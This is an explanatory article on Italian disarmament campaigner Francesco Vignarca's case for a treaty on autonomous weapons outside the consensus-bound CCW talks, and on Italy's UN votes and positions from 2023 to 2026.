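# Francesco Vignarca on Italy's stance at the UN and CCW talks on killer robots

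## Vignarca, his network and the two UN forums

Francesco Vignarca is an Italian disarmament campaigner. He coordinates campaigns for the Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo, the Italian Peace and Disarmament Network (here "the Network"), and speaks in Italy for Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets on their own. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Francesco Vignarca* (2023), he mentions master's degrees in astrophysics and local development, and says he wanted to bring numbers to an Italian peace movement that had argued mostly from ethics. According to the Forum on the Arms Trade's profile *Francesco Vignarca*, he was national coordinator of the Rete Italiana per il Disarmo from 2004 and later became campaigns coordinator of its successor, the Network. He also works on arms exports, military spending and nuclear weapons.

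States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, in a forum where a single objection can stop a decision. Vignarca argues that this lets a few powers block a treaty, and that states should negotiate elsewhere if Geneva fails.

IANSA's *La Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo* records that the Network was formed on 21 September 2020, when the Disarmament Network (Rete Italiana per il Disarmo), founded in 2004, merged with a separate Peace Network, founded in 2014. Vignarca says it has more than 60 national member organisations, including some trade unions. The Disarmament Network had already taken up the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Italy in 2013, the year the coalition started in London in April, with technical help from the Italian campaign against landmines. In the Wilson Center interview, Vignarca also says campaigners should press politicians, criticise them, and say "bravo" when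 they have earned it, as he did over Italy's UN vote in 2023.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No treaty defines these weapons yet, but the working definitions are similar. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describe them in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* as systems that "select targets and apply force without human intervention". Diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners use the term "killer robots".

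The government experts who discuss the subject in Geneva have a longer definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their draft of that December, describes such a weapon as a combination of arms and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under the draft, a system still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand or if its users only mean to destroy objects. Somebody always launches the weapon, and somebody has told it what kind of thing to look for, but it is autonomous because nobody picks the particular target. According to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the user probably won't know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

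A remotely piloted drone, however advanced, is outside the definition because a human pilot chooses the target and fires. Software that only proposes targets is also outside it, since a person still has to accept the proposal and order the strike. Vignarca made the same distinction in a talk in December 2023, when he said that the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza was not yet at the level of autonomous weapons, though he found it deeply troubling.

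Definitions seem to differ on whether a weapon supervised by a human counts as autonomous. According to IAI, the Italian international affairs institute, Human Rights Watch distinguishes three kinds of weapon. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", it selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator can cancel the attack. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without any human input, and IAI reports that Human Rights Watch calls only this kind an "autonomous weapon". The wording of the experts' Geneva draft seems to cover weapons with a human "on the loop" as well, because they find, choose and attack targets unaided if the supervisor does nothing.

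These distinctions also explain how people can say both that autonomous weapons are already here and that they have not yet arrived. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) quotes Laurent Gisel of the ICRC saying that armies already use such systems on the battlefield, but also reports that experts know of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon directly targeted people. Both can be true if the systems now in use are aimed at objects or still involve a person at some stage.

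### Meaningful human control

In the December 2023 talk, Vignarca avoided the problem of definition by defining the permitted weapon instead. Under his definition, engineers may invent any weapon and build it however they like, as long as a person keeps meaningful control over it. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, traces diplomats' support for this idea to the first informal meetings in Geneva, in 2014 and 2015.

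In an interview published by Archivio Disarmo (2026), Fabrizio Battistelli, a sociologist who heads that research institute and campaigns alongside Vignarca, gives the example of an officer who has ten seconds to approve or reject a target chosen by software. If the target were a van (a detail added here), ten seconds would be too short to ask why the software marked it as an enemy vehicle or to find out who is standing next to it. The officer would probably say yes, and a human would have approved the strike without controlling it. The same officer would have control if given live pictures, several minutes, some knowledge of the mistakes the software tends to make, and a way to call the attack off.

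In the ten-second version, the weapon is not autonomous, since a person gives the order, but it still fails the campaign's test. An autonomous weapon could also count as under human control, at least in the diplomats' version of control. The experts' draft would let states use autonomous weapons with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The machine could not significantly change its own mission without a human, and its users would have to be able to switch it off in time or rely on a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism.

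The draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without the word "meaningful". A former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs writes in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the United States told the 2016 meeting it preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft reads like a compromise between the two wordings, and "context-appropriate" plausibly leaves armies more room to decide how much control a situation needs.

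Supporters of a "ban" differ on which weapons it should cover. In 2018 the coalition sought to prohibit all fully autonomous weapons. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict the rest.

### How Geneva decides

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty, in force since 1983. It has a general framework and five protocols, each on a type of weapon, as the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. Its 128 states parties can add protocols, as they did to prohibit blinding lasers before those weapons had spread. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the natural outcome of the Geneva talks.

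Reaching a protocol takes several steps. The states parties hold an annual meeting and, about every five years, a Review Conference. Either can give a mandate to the Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group"), which is open to all parties and where the discussions are between governments, not independent scientists. The group works on a draft and adopts a report, which goes back to the states parties. They may extend the mandate, change it or replace it with a negotiating mandate, which is an instruction to negotiate a legal text. Negotiations on a protocol would begin only after the states parties had agreed a negotiating mandate.

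Each of these steps needs consensus, which means that no state party objects. The 128 states parties don't all have to vote in favour, because a state that stays silent doesn't block a decision. A determined opponent can therefore block progress at several points, by objecting to the mandate, the group's report, the decision to negotiate or the final text.

The consensus rule also applies to procedural matters. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) records that the parties could not confirm their rules of procedure at the annual meeting of November 2023. A year later, Russia refused to confirm the rules without new restrictions on observers, and the whole meeting was held informally. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, writes that Russia took the conference "hostage". Varella is plainly a critic of how states use consensus, but the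 official 2023 report shows the same weakness.

According to the former High Representative, the power of one state to block decisions mattered to governments when they sent the subject to the CCW. There is also a more respectable reason for choosing such a forum. Prizeman (2026) points out that UN disarmament talks have traditionally sought consensus whatever their formal rules, because states think agreement by all gives legitimacy to decisions that affect their security.

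### How New York decides

The First Committee is the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and all 193 UN members sit in it. States table draft resolutions, which the committee can adopt by majority vote. The text then goes to the full General Assembly, where the same states vote again. On 6 November 2025 the committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In the CCW, an objection from one state party would have blocked it.

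The weakness of this route is that such resolutions are not binding. Miklai makes this point in *Ban or Boundaries* about the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, from 2023, and says it had only symbolic power. A majority can ask the Secretary-General for a report, arrange further talks or open treaty negotiations, but a treaty binds only the states that join it.

Suppose 120 of the CCW's 128 parties back a proposal to start negotiating a treaty on human control, five stay silent and three object. The chair finds no consensus and the proposal fails. It would still fail if two of the three objectors changed their minds. The remaining option is usually to weaken the text until the last objector can accept it.

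In the First Committee, the same 120 members vote yes, the same three vote no, and the other 70 abstain or stay away. The proposal passes there and again in the full Assembly, so negotiations can start. The three can still refuse to take part, and if they don't sign the resulting treaty, they remain free to build the weapons. Whether a treaty without them is worth having remains an open question.

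The numbers are invented, but they resemble what Haski (2026) reported from the November 2026 Review Conference in *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l’umanità*. More than a hundred countries wanted a ban, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

### The dates, and the 2026 target

The formal talks began when the expert group first met, from 13 to 17 November 2017, after an earlier session did not take place because states had not paid their dues. The CCW's Fifth Review Conference, held from 12 to 16 December 2016, had set up the group, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) confirms. Miklai dates the group's work from 2013, which is too early. According to the timeline of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the CCW parties decided that year to hold an informal meeting, and informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Some texts call the April 2018 session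 the "fifth" meeting, which is right if one counts the three informal ones.

The group's instructions grew firmer over time. In 2016 the parties asked it to explore the subject and agree on possible recommendations. In 2021 they asked for "possible measures". In November 2023 they told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the elements might end up in a treaty or in a declaration with no legal force. The group therefore had a mandate to draft but not yet to negotiate. It was to finish preferably before the end of 2025 and report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Reaching Critical Will reported that the discussions were closed to civil society, so campaigners could not watch states settle these terms. In a session transcribed by the United Nations (2026), the group's chair told diplomats that it had adopted its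 final report on 4 September 2026.

The other deadline is 2026. Guterres and Spoljaric jointly appealed to states on 5 October 2023 to open negotiations on a binding treaty and conclude them by that year, according to UNODA's *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023). Guterres had first set the deadline in July, in the policy paper *New Agenda for Peace*, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

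Miklai attributes the 2026 target to the General Assembly's 2023 resolution. But according to the Network's statement at the time, which Atlas of Wars carried, the resolution stopped short of calling for negotiations, and the date came from the joint appeal Guterres and Spoljaric had made a month earlier. The target therefore comes from two officials who can't compel any government. When they renewed their call on 25 August 2026, states had yet to decide whether to start treaty talks, so in practice the deadline for finishing them could no longer be met.

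### Where his views are on record

Vignarca has expressed his views in talks, interviews, articles and the Network's press releases, mostly in Italian. His fullest known statement on autonomous weapons is a talk he gave on 6 December 2023 at a round table at Sapienza University in Rome. The organisers' press release, Archivio Disarmo's *Le guerre in mano alle macchine, il Premio Nobel Parisi* (2023), includes only a few sentences from him, including his remark that the impact is "more political than technological".

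Archivio Disarmo's *Killer robots, oggi al Senato l'incontro per fermare le armi autonome letali* (2026) has a later quotation, from a meeting at the Italian Senate. It opens almost word for word like the one from 2023, calling on people who work for peace to push for new norms. He may be repeating a set formula, or a press officer may have reused the earlier text, so the quotation is weak evidence of how his thinking developed in between. The long Wilson Center interview is in English, but it is mostly about nuclear weapons and is more useful for understanding his general outlook than his views on the CCW.

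Vignarca works for the Network and may well have written or approved its releases, but it is safer to treat a statement in them as the Network's position unless it carries his name. The Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *Dal dibattito in sede ONU forte convergenza* (2018), for example, lists him at the bottom as the Italian press contact, while its quotations come from Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch and the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

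## Vignarca's case against consensus and for a treaty outside the CCW

Vignarca spoke at Sapienza about a month after the First Committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, and he told the audience that for once they could be pleased with Italy's vote. He complained about Geneva late in the talk, after arguing that rules for war are worth having at all. His case for leaving Geneva depends heavily on that earlier argument.

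### Rules that armies break

Vignarca said it annoys him when people answer an appeal to humanitarian law by pointing out that violations happen anyway. Murders happen too, but nobody proposes removing murder from the criminal code. A rule sets out what people ought to do and makes it possible to punish those who don't. Laws also change behaviour over time, which is partly why people in 2023 act differently from people in 1823.

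This is a good answer to the claim that a rule is useless if people break it. It is weaker as an argument for a treaty, because criminal law binds a murderer without his consent, while a treaty binds only the governments that join.

Vignarca also cited the Martens Clause, a principle from the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under it, basic principles of humanity protect people caught up in a war even where no treaty covers their case. He concluded that governments must protect civilians even when designing weapons that do not yet exist. A government could argue that it needs no new treaty if general principles already cover every future weapon. Battistelli addressed this argument at the Senate meeting of January 2026. According to Archivio Disarmo, he said the United States and Russia consider the existing principles sufficient, and he answered that they are necessary but too general, so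 states should sign specific rules as well.

### Drones and the threshold for war

Vignarca wants a rule specifically on autonomous weapons because he thinks they would make wars easier to start. He compared them to gunpowder, which he said changed how people thought about war and lowered the threshold for it. His main evidence was drones. He described a man in Las Vegas who says goodbye to his wife and children in the morning, drives to a compound, steers a drone over Pakistan with a joystick and presses a button. Sending a pilot from a base in Afghanistan takes logistics that the public can see. A drone is cheaper and less visible, so politicians approve its use more readily. He argued that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold further.

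The mechanism is plausible, but he gave no figures, and his examples were partly out of date. He spoke of dozens of drone raids still going on in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Syria and Yemen, though American strikes in Pakistan had nearly ended by 2018. It is also unclear how much autonomy would add to the effect. A remotely piloted drone already keeps the attacker's pilots out of danger, which is probably the largest political advantage. Autonomy mostly reduces the need for operators and radio links, so it might affect how many weapons a government can send at once more than whether it attacks.

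Vignarca wanted states to act before the weapons spread, which campaigners have seldom persuaded them to do. Campaigners won bans on landmines only after the mines had been used for decades. He recalled that in the 1970s and 1980s, military magazines and promotional videos praised the mine as a perfect soldier who never eats, drinks or sleeps and is always on guard. In 2023 he thought there was still time, because semi-autonomous systems existed but fully autonomous ones did not. By January 2026 he sounded more worried, telling the Senate meeting that AI weapons were bringing "total autonomy" ever closer. The remarks Archivio Disarmo quotes from that meeting don't mention consensus or a treaty outside the CCW, so they don't show whether he has changed his mind about either.

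### Defining the permitted weapon

Vignarca suggested getting around the dispute over definitions in Geneva by defining the permitted weapon. Noel Sharkey, a co-founder of the campaign, had made the same suggestion in April 2018, when he said that states could get past their disagreements by agreeing on a principle of human control, as the Rete Italiana per il Disarmo reported at the time.

Vignarca insists on keeping a person involved because, he argues, war breaks the assumptions on which any model rests. He illustrated this with the joke about a physicist who can calculate how many eggs a hen lays, provided the hen is spherical. He also compared war to the *Ocean's Eleven* films, in which thieves find a way round even a perfect security system. In his view, a machine analyses a messy situation as if it were tidy, and it can't reason about what looks wrong or feel empathy. He asked who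 is at fault if an AI system picks a target and the bomb hits a school: the pilot, the colonel who sent him, or the data.

Some later evidence supports his distrust. In November 2026 Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published tests of 14 models on drone images. The models repeatedly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets (Cavalli, 2026, *Killer robot, l'Italia favorevole a un trattato bloccato da Usa e Russia*). The tests involved no real weapons or drone flights, so the result may not carry over to purpose-built military systems.

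Whether a treaty needs to define these weapons is disputed. IAI calls a definition indispensable for regulating them, but concedes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never defines a nuclear weapon. That example supports Vignarca only a little, because governments rarely disagree about whether something is a nuclear bomb, while autonomy comes in degrees. Under his approach, diplomats would still have to agree on what counts as "meaningful" control, and whether someone like Battistelli's ten-second officer has it.

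### "Vietnam" and the football images

Vignarca told the audience that the consensus rule had let the great powers stall in Geneva. He called the convention a "Vietnam", and also spoke of a "Cambodia" and of ten years spent in its swamps.

His other images come from football. *Melina* means passing the ball around among your own players to run down the clock. *Catenaccio*, literally a door bolt, is the very defensive style for which Italian teams became famous. He said this is what you do when you are losing the match, but a football team wastes time when it is ahead or happy with a draw. He probably meant that the powers were losing the argument. The stalemate still suited them very well, because every year without a treaty left them free to develop the weapons.

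The April 2018 talks partly support his argument. Delegations from 82 countries attended, and nearly all those who spoke stressed human control. Austria and others proposed that the CCW negotiate a binding instrument. According to the Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, five states explicitly refused: France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Acheson (2023) described similar resistance to limits from a few highly militarised states at the expert group's March 2023 session. By September 2026, Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, was naming only the United States, Israel and Russia as opponents of a binding treaty, in TGCOM24's *Armi letali autonome, van Rooijen (Stop Killer Robots)* (2026). The group of open opponents seems to have shrunk, but three states can still block a treaty under the consensus rule.

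But in April 2018 the campaign counted only 26 countries in favour of a ban, and one of them, China, wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons. For part of Vignarca's ten years, then, there was no majority for the powers to block, and even a majority vote in 2018 might not have produced a ban.

Russia has openly made a case for its opposition, though "time-wasting" also suggests that the blockers had no real one. TechInformed reports that its delegate, explaining a vote against a UN resolution, said such weapons "can be more effective than a human operator" and can reduce errors. A government that believes this has a reason to say no, even if others may doubt it. Vignarca himself called that decade fundamental, because a law that works needs careful thought about definitions and about how states would apply it.

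### The outside route

Vignarca said majority voting makes the First Committee and the General Assembly more democratic "in a certain sense", and that the countries that had tried to block regulation would no longer be able to. He still hoped for a unanimous result in Geneva, but if the talks there produced nothing, he said, states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they had with the Ottawa and Oslo conventions and the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

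Haski similarly wrote after the Review Conference of November 2026 that a democratic world would have prohibited these weapons. Both men are counting governments, and a small island state has the same vote as India, which may be why Vignarca added "in a certain sense". Before the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots also asked states to start negotiations "with all those who are willing to do so".

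Vignarca does not mention in his talk that majority voting and a treaty outside the CCW are separate. Two of his three precedents did not need a UN vote to begin.

### Three treaties that left a blocked forum

The Ottawa convention bans anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996 the CCW's members finished revising their protocol on mines, but because they needed consensus, they agreed only on tighter limits, not a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a ban. Willing states negotiated the convention in Oslo and signed it in Ottawa on 3 December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not join. Italy had been one of the world's larger producers of mines, but it signed at once and ratified in 1999.

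Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode keep killing people, as mines do. At the CCW's November 2006 Review Conference, states could not agree to negotiate a ban on them, so Norway announced its own process. The resulting treaty, which Vignarca calls the Oslo convention, opened for signature on 3 December 2008. The same six powers stayed out, and Italy again joined, ratifying in 2011.

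The nuclear ban is the only one of the three treaties that used the route he praised in the talk. The blocked forum was the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body of 65 states that also works by consensus and had negotiated no treaty since 1996. On 27 October 2016 the First Committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to open talks the next year. Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *All'Onu 123 Paesi per un Trattato di messa al bando* (2016) lists Italy among the 38. In December the full Assembly confirmed the decision by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly confirms resolution to launch nuclear weapon ban treaty negotiations* (2016). SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the mandate was for talks "under General Assembly rules", so no single state could stop them. Negotiators adopted the treaty in July 2017.

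No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty. North Korea even voted for the talks in October 2016 (Cirincione, 2016, *The Historic UN Vote On Banning Nuclear Weapons*) and then stayed out of the treaty, so a yes vote in New York commits a government to very little. Italy, which hosts American nuclear weapons, did not take part in the negotiations and has not joined either.

In 2016, Vignarca said in a release from the Rete Italiana per il Disarmo that many countries had kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and had grown tired of waiting for the nuclear powers to keep theirs. In 2023 he applied much the same reasoning to the CCW talks in Geneva.

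Vignarca's precedents show that negotiating outside the CCW is fast. The landmine and cluster treaties each took about two years or less from the failure in the CCW, and the nuclear ban took less than nine months from the first vote. The precedents also show that Italy doesn't automatically follow Washington, since it joined two treaties that the United States refused. On autonomous weapons, though, Italy's ambassador Leonardo Bencini has said that the instrument should eventually be a protocol to the CCW, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. Vignarca proposes a treaty outside the CCW instead of such a protocol.

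The precedents also weaken his account of what went wrong. If Canada and Norway could each start a treaty process by inviting other governments, some state could have done the same for autonomous weapons at any point since 2014, but none did. The consensus rule explains why the Geneva talks produced no treaty, but not why the willing states stayed in them. Presumably they hoped to persuade the major powers to join, or no government wanted the expense and work of leading a separate process.

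Individual states can still block a treaty after it leaves a consensus forum. India blocked the nuclear test ban in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it. But the treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and some of them haven't ratified it. The Ottawa convention required ratification by any 40 states and reached that number within about a year.

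### The blinding laser exception

Vignarca named one earlier preventive ban that succeeded, the prohibition of blinding lasers. (The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit, is arguably another.) The laser ban is an awkward example for him because it is a CCW protocol, so the forum he compared to a swamp produced the kind of treaty he wants. The convention's members adopted it by consensus in Vienna in October 1995, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined.

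It worked for reasons that may not apply again. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies can keep their rangefinders and target designators. The United States had also changed its policy shortly before the conference and given up such weapons, and few armies had come to depend on them. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful for many military tasks, and the powers that oppose a treaty are investing in it.

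Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reports that the 128 parties also reached consensus on autonomous weapons in September 2026, agreeing on basic elements for defining the weapons and their use. Vignarca's claim is therefore too broad. States can agree on texts in the CCW, even preventive bans, but they can't get an obligation that a determined military power doesn't want.

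### The absent powers

The obvious objection to an outside treaty is that the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out. Its members would then be giving up weapons that many of them were never going to build, while the main developers carried on. Campaigners have long known this. In the 2016 release, Lisa Clark, of a member organisation of Vignarca's network, said that a nuclear ban without the nuclear powers would not be enough for full disarmament. Alongside the ban, she wanted a movement that would reach into those governments and turn their arsenals from a symbol of power into a "medal of shame".

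In the same release, Beatrice Fihn, who then directed the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, gave the standard reply that the treaty would not make the weapons vanish but would set a legal standard that stigmatised them. The network expected the pressure to be greatest on countries such as Italy that rely on an ally's bombs.

There is decent evidence that stigma works against landmines, even on states outside the treaty. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Similarly, Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016. Companies answer to investors and foreign customers as well as to their own government, which is probably why the campaigners invited Marco Carlizzi, chairman of the Italian fund manager Etica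 Sgr, to speak at the Senate in January 2026.

The nuclear weapons ban is weak evidence for a treaty outside the CCW. *C7 Policy Recommendations*, which the International Peace Bureau wrote with the Network, reports that the ban had 70 states parties and 93 signatories by early 2024. But the pressure campaigners expected has not changed Italy's position. Pressenza quotes Vignarca still criticising the government for accepting deterrence and asking whether Italians are "allies" or "subjects" in NATO.

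War has since weakened the better precedents too. Russia has used both mines and cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Several countries have withdrawn from the landmine treaty, as Burkhalter (2026) notes, including Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia. These withdrawals may be a harder problem for Vignarca than the absence of the major powers. He compared treaties to the law on murder, but people cannot withdraw from criminal law the way states can withdraw from a treaty when they feel threatened.

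Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatize than landmines or bomblets. A photograph is evidence of those, but an autonomous drone can differ from a human-controlled one only in its software. A government accused of letting a machine choose the target can say that a person approved it. Giorgio Parisi, the Nobel physicist who spoke after Vignarca at Sapienza, said that treaties become possible once experts from each country can agree on what can be controlled. For autonomous weapons, that agreement would probably have to cover records of who approved what, which armies are reluctant to share.

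States could still have both a strong treaty without the major powers and a weak one with them, as they do for landmines. The revised CCW protocol of 1996 binds the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel to some limits on mines, while the Ottawa convention binds its members to a full ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW could likewise exist alongside a CCW protocol, if the major powers would accept even a modest one.

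### The G7 proposal

At the end of the round table, Vignarca proposed that Civil 7, the official civil society track of the G7, add autonomous weapons to its demands under Italy's upcoming presidency. The G7 is a group of six large Western economies and Japan. Civil 7 had gained a working group on nuclear disarmament during Japan's presidency in 2023. Battistelli, who was chairing the round table, asked whether the government would listen, then told everyone to delete the question mark.

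Only a weaker version of the proposal survived. Vignarca became one of the two coordinators of the 2024 working group on peace, common security and nuclear disarmament. The recommendations published by the International Peace Bureau ask the G7 to expand treaties on new military technologies, "including artificial intelligence, cyber warfare, space weaponry, and unmanned vehicles or drones", but don't mention autonomous weapons or human control. Nuclear weapons have their own section, and the comment printed under Vignarca's name is about military spending. In *IPB Speech at Civil 7 on Fostering Peacebuilding*, a speaker from the Bureau did list autonomous weapons among technologies with too little regulation.

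The most prominent call for a ban came from Pope Francis, who asked the G7 leaders at their June 2024 summit in Apulia to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as LatestLY reports. Their communiqué instead called for responsible use of military AI and encouraged more states to endorse voluntary declarations. The G7 was always unlikely to agree on a treaty because, like the CCW, it works by consensus, and its members include three of the five states that had refused negotiations in 2018.

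## Italy's votes and statements from 2023 to autumn 2026, and his verdict on them

Seven months before it hosted that G7 summit, Italy co-sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Vignarca praised this vote at Sapienza, and if anything he understated Italy's support. Italy was one of the 27 states that sponsored the original draft, the United Nations' *Systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (2023). The resolution had 43 sponsors by the time of the vote, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). Sponsoring is a stronger commitment than voting, since a sponsor backs the text in public before anyone knows the result. The Network did name Italy as a co-sponsor in the press release that Atlas of Wars carried.

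In the printed version of his talk, Vignarca wrongly describes the vote as creating an advisory body on AI. States asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, and they put the subject on the next year's agenda. Guterres had announced a UN advisory body on AI a few days before the vote, so Vignarca, or whoever transcribed him, probably confused the two.

### Three resolutions in three years

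The vote totals below give states in favour, against and abstaining.

| Year and draft | What states asked for | First Committee | Full Assembly | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, L.56 (resolution 78/241) | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Sponsored it and voted yes |
| 2024, L.77 (resolution 79/62) | Two days of informal talks in New York in 2025, open to all UN members | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Voted yes, did not sponsor |
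| 2025, L.41 | That CCW parties finish the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation" | 156–5–8 | Unconfirmed | Did not sponsor; vote unconfirmed |

The United Nations' official minutes, *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), record Italy's yes vote in 2023. States also voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the draft, and Italy voted to keep one on human rights that Russia, India and three others wanted to delete. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Assemblea Generale delle Nazioni Unite*, a tally of Italy's votes, lists Italy as a sponsor for the final vote in the full Assembly in 2023. The Centre's tally for the following session lists Italy only as voting in favour.

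It is unclear why Italy stopped sponsoring. In the lists that Stop Killer Robots published, 19 of the 2023 sponsors are missing in 2024, including Italy, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark. The 2024 draft set up talks in New York, which may have deterred Italy because it thinks the CCW is the right place for the subject. But Stop Killer Robots reports that the 2025 draft contained no new round of New York talks, and Italy still wasn't on the list.

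Unlike some of its allies, Italy voted yes again in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania among the states that abstained. All five had voted yes in the committee a year earlier.

Italy probably voted yes again in 2025, because two months earlier it had publicly called for the same move from the draft elements to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots gives the vote totals and sponsors for that year, but not how each country voted. It is also unconfirmed whether the First Committee adopted a fourth resolution in autumn 2026.

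No reaction from Vignarca to the 2024 or 2025 votes has been found. He may well have commented, since he speaks and writes often, but his praise from 2023 isn't evidence of what he thought of the later votes. His international coalition, Stop Killer Robots, was unhappy with both texts. Its *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) complained that a few highly militarised states had got the resolution cut back, and it asked for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". This is close to Vignarca's own complaint about Geneva, but the resolution was cut back in New York, where no state has a veto and sponsors will weaken a text to win a large majority.

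### How much a yes vote meant

The United States also voted yes in 2023. Its delegate told the committee that Washington was pleased to support the draft, but that "the time is not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". She said the United States would not support a parallel process outside the CCW's expert group. South Korea and Japan voted yes as well. South Korea warned against setting an arbitrary deadline, and in May 2024 Japan told the Secretary-General that the talks should produce effective rules rather than legally binding ones.

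These governments could vote for the resolution because it committed them to little. Its first operative paragraph stresses the expert group in Geneva as a place for urgent action. Russia still voted no, partly because it saw the draft as an attempt to move the subject out of the CCW and into the UN. On the wording alone, the American reading seems better, and it also explains how Italy could sponsor the resolution while strongly preferring the CCW.

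Vignarca is right that nobody can block a majority in the General Assembly when it votes on resolutions. But the 164 votes in 2023 don't show that 164 states, or even most of them, would vote to open treaty talks, since some came from governments that had just explained why they didn't want any. There may well be a majority for a treaty anyway, given Haski's figure of more than a hundred countries that want a ban.

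Vignarca was right to be pleased with Italy. Unlike the United States and Japan, Italy followed its vote by asking for new rules with the force of a treaty.

### What Italy would prohibit and what it would regulate

Italy set out its position most fully in May 2024, in its submission to the Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which states had requested in the resolution. Italy proposed a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, and regulate the rest.

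The prohibited tier covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate or control. It also covers any system "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Most of this is already illegal. A weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians is unlawful whether or not it is autonomous, so the clause about human control probably adds the most. Italy did not propose a separate ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC wants one, and Kiribati, another sponsor of the 2023 resolution, asked for one in the same report.

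For the regulated tier, Italy listed testing, operator training, and limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. It also wanted a mandatory way to switch the weapon off. Italy would regulate a system rather than prohibit it if a person kept at least "the final crucial function", meaning the decision whether to use force on a target that the machine has already found and selected.

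Suppose a drone finds a van, classifies it as an enemy vehicle and shows an officer a button to approve an attack. Under Italy's formula, the officer's decision is enough to keep the drone from being prohibited, and the formula sets no minimum time for making it. Battistelli's officer, who has ten seconds to approve a target, would satisfy the formula, though a campaigner for meaningful human control would want to know much more about how the officer used that time. Elsewhere in the submission, Italy says that people throughout the chain of command must adequately understand how the system works. Using the drone this way might therefore still break Italy's rules, but the drone itself would be legal.

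Italy's position on weapons that make the final decision themselves is less clear. Italy says a human decision at the end is enough to avoid the ban, but doesn't say it is necessary. In the same passage, it says that systems with "decision-making autonomy in critical functions" could be lawful and belong in the regulated tier. The submission can be read as banning every weapon that fires without a human decision, or only those that nobody controls in any way. Vignarca would presumably much prefer the first reading.

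### A narrow definition

In a September 2025 statement to the expert group, Italy defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention (Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, *Section I*, 2025). It wanted all three verbs in the text because, in its view, a weapon must be autonomous in all three phases to qualify.

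Under this definition the drone with the button is not an autonomous weapon, so a protocol that used the definition would leave it to existing law. Yet in 2024 Italy had used that kind of system to illustrate what states should regulate. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless Italy changed its mind or meant the 2024 passage loosely. The difference matters because weapons that propose a target and wait for quick human approval are already in wide use.

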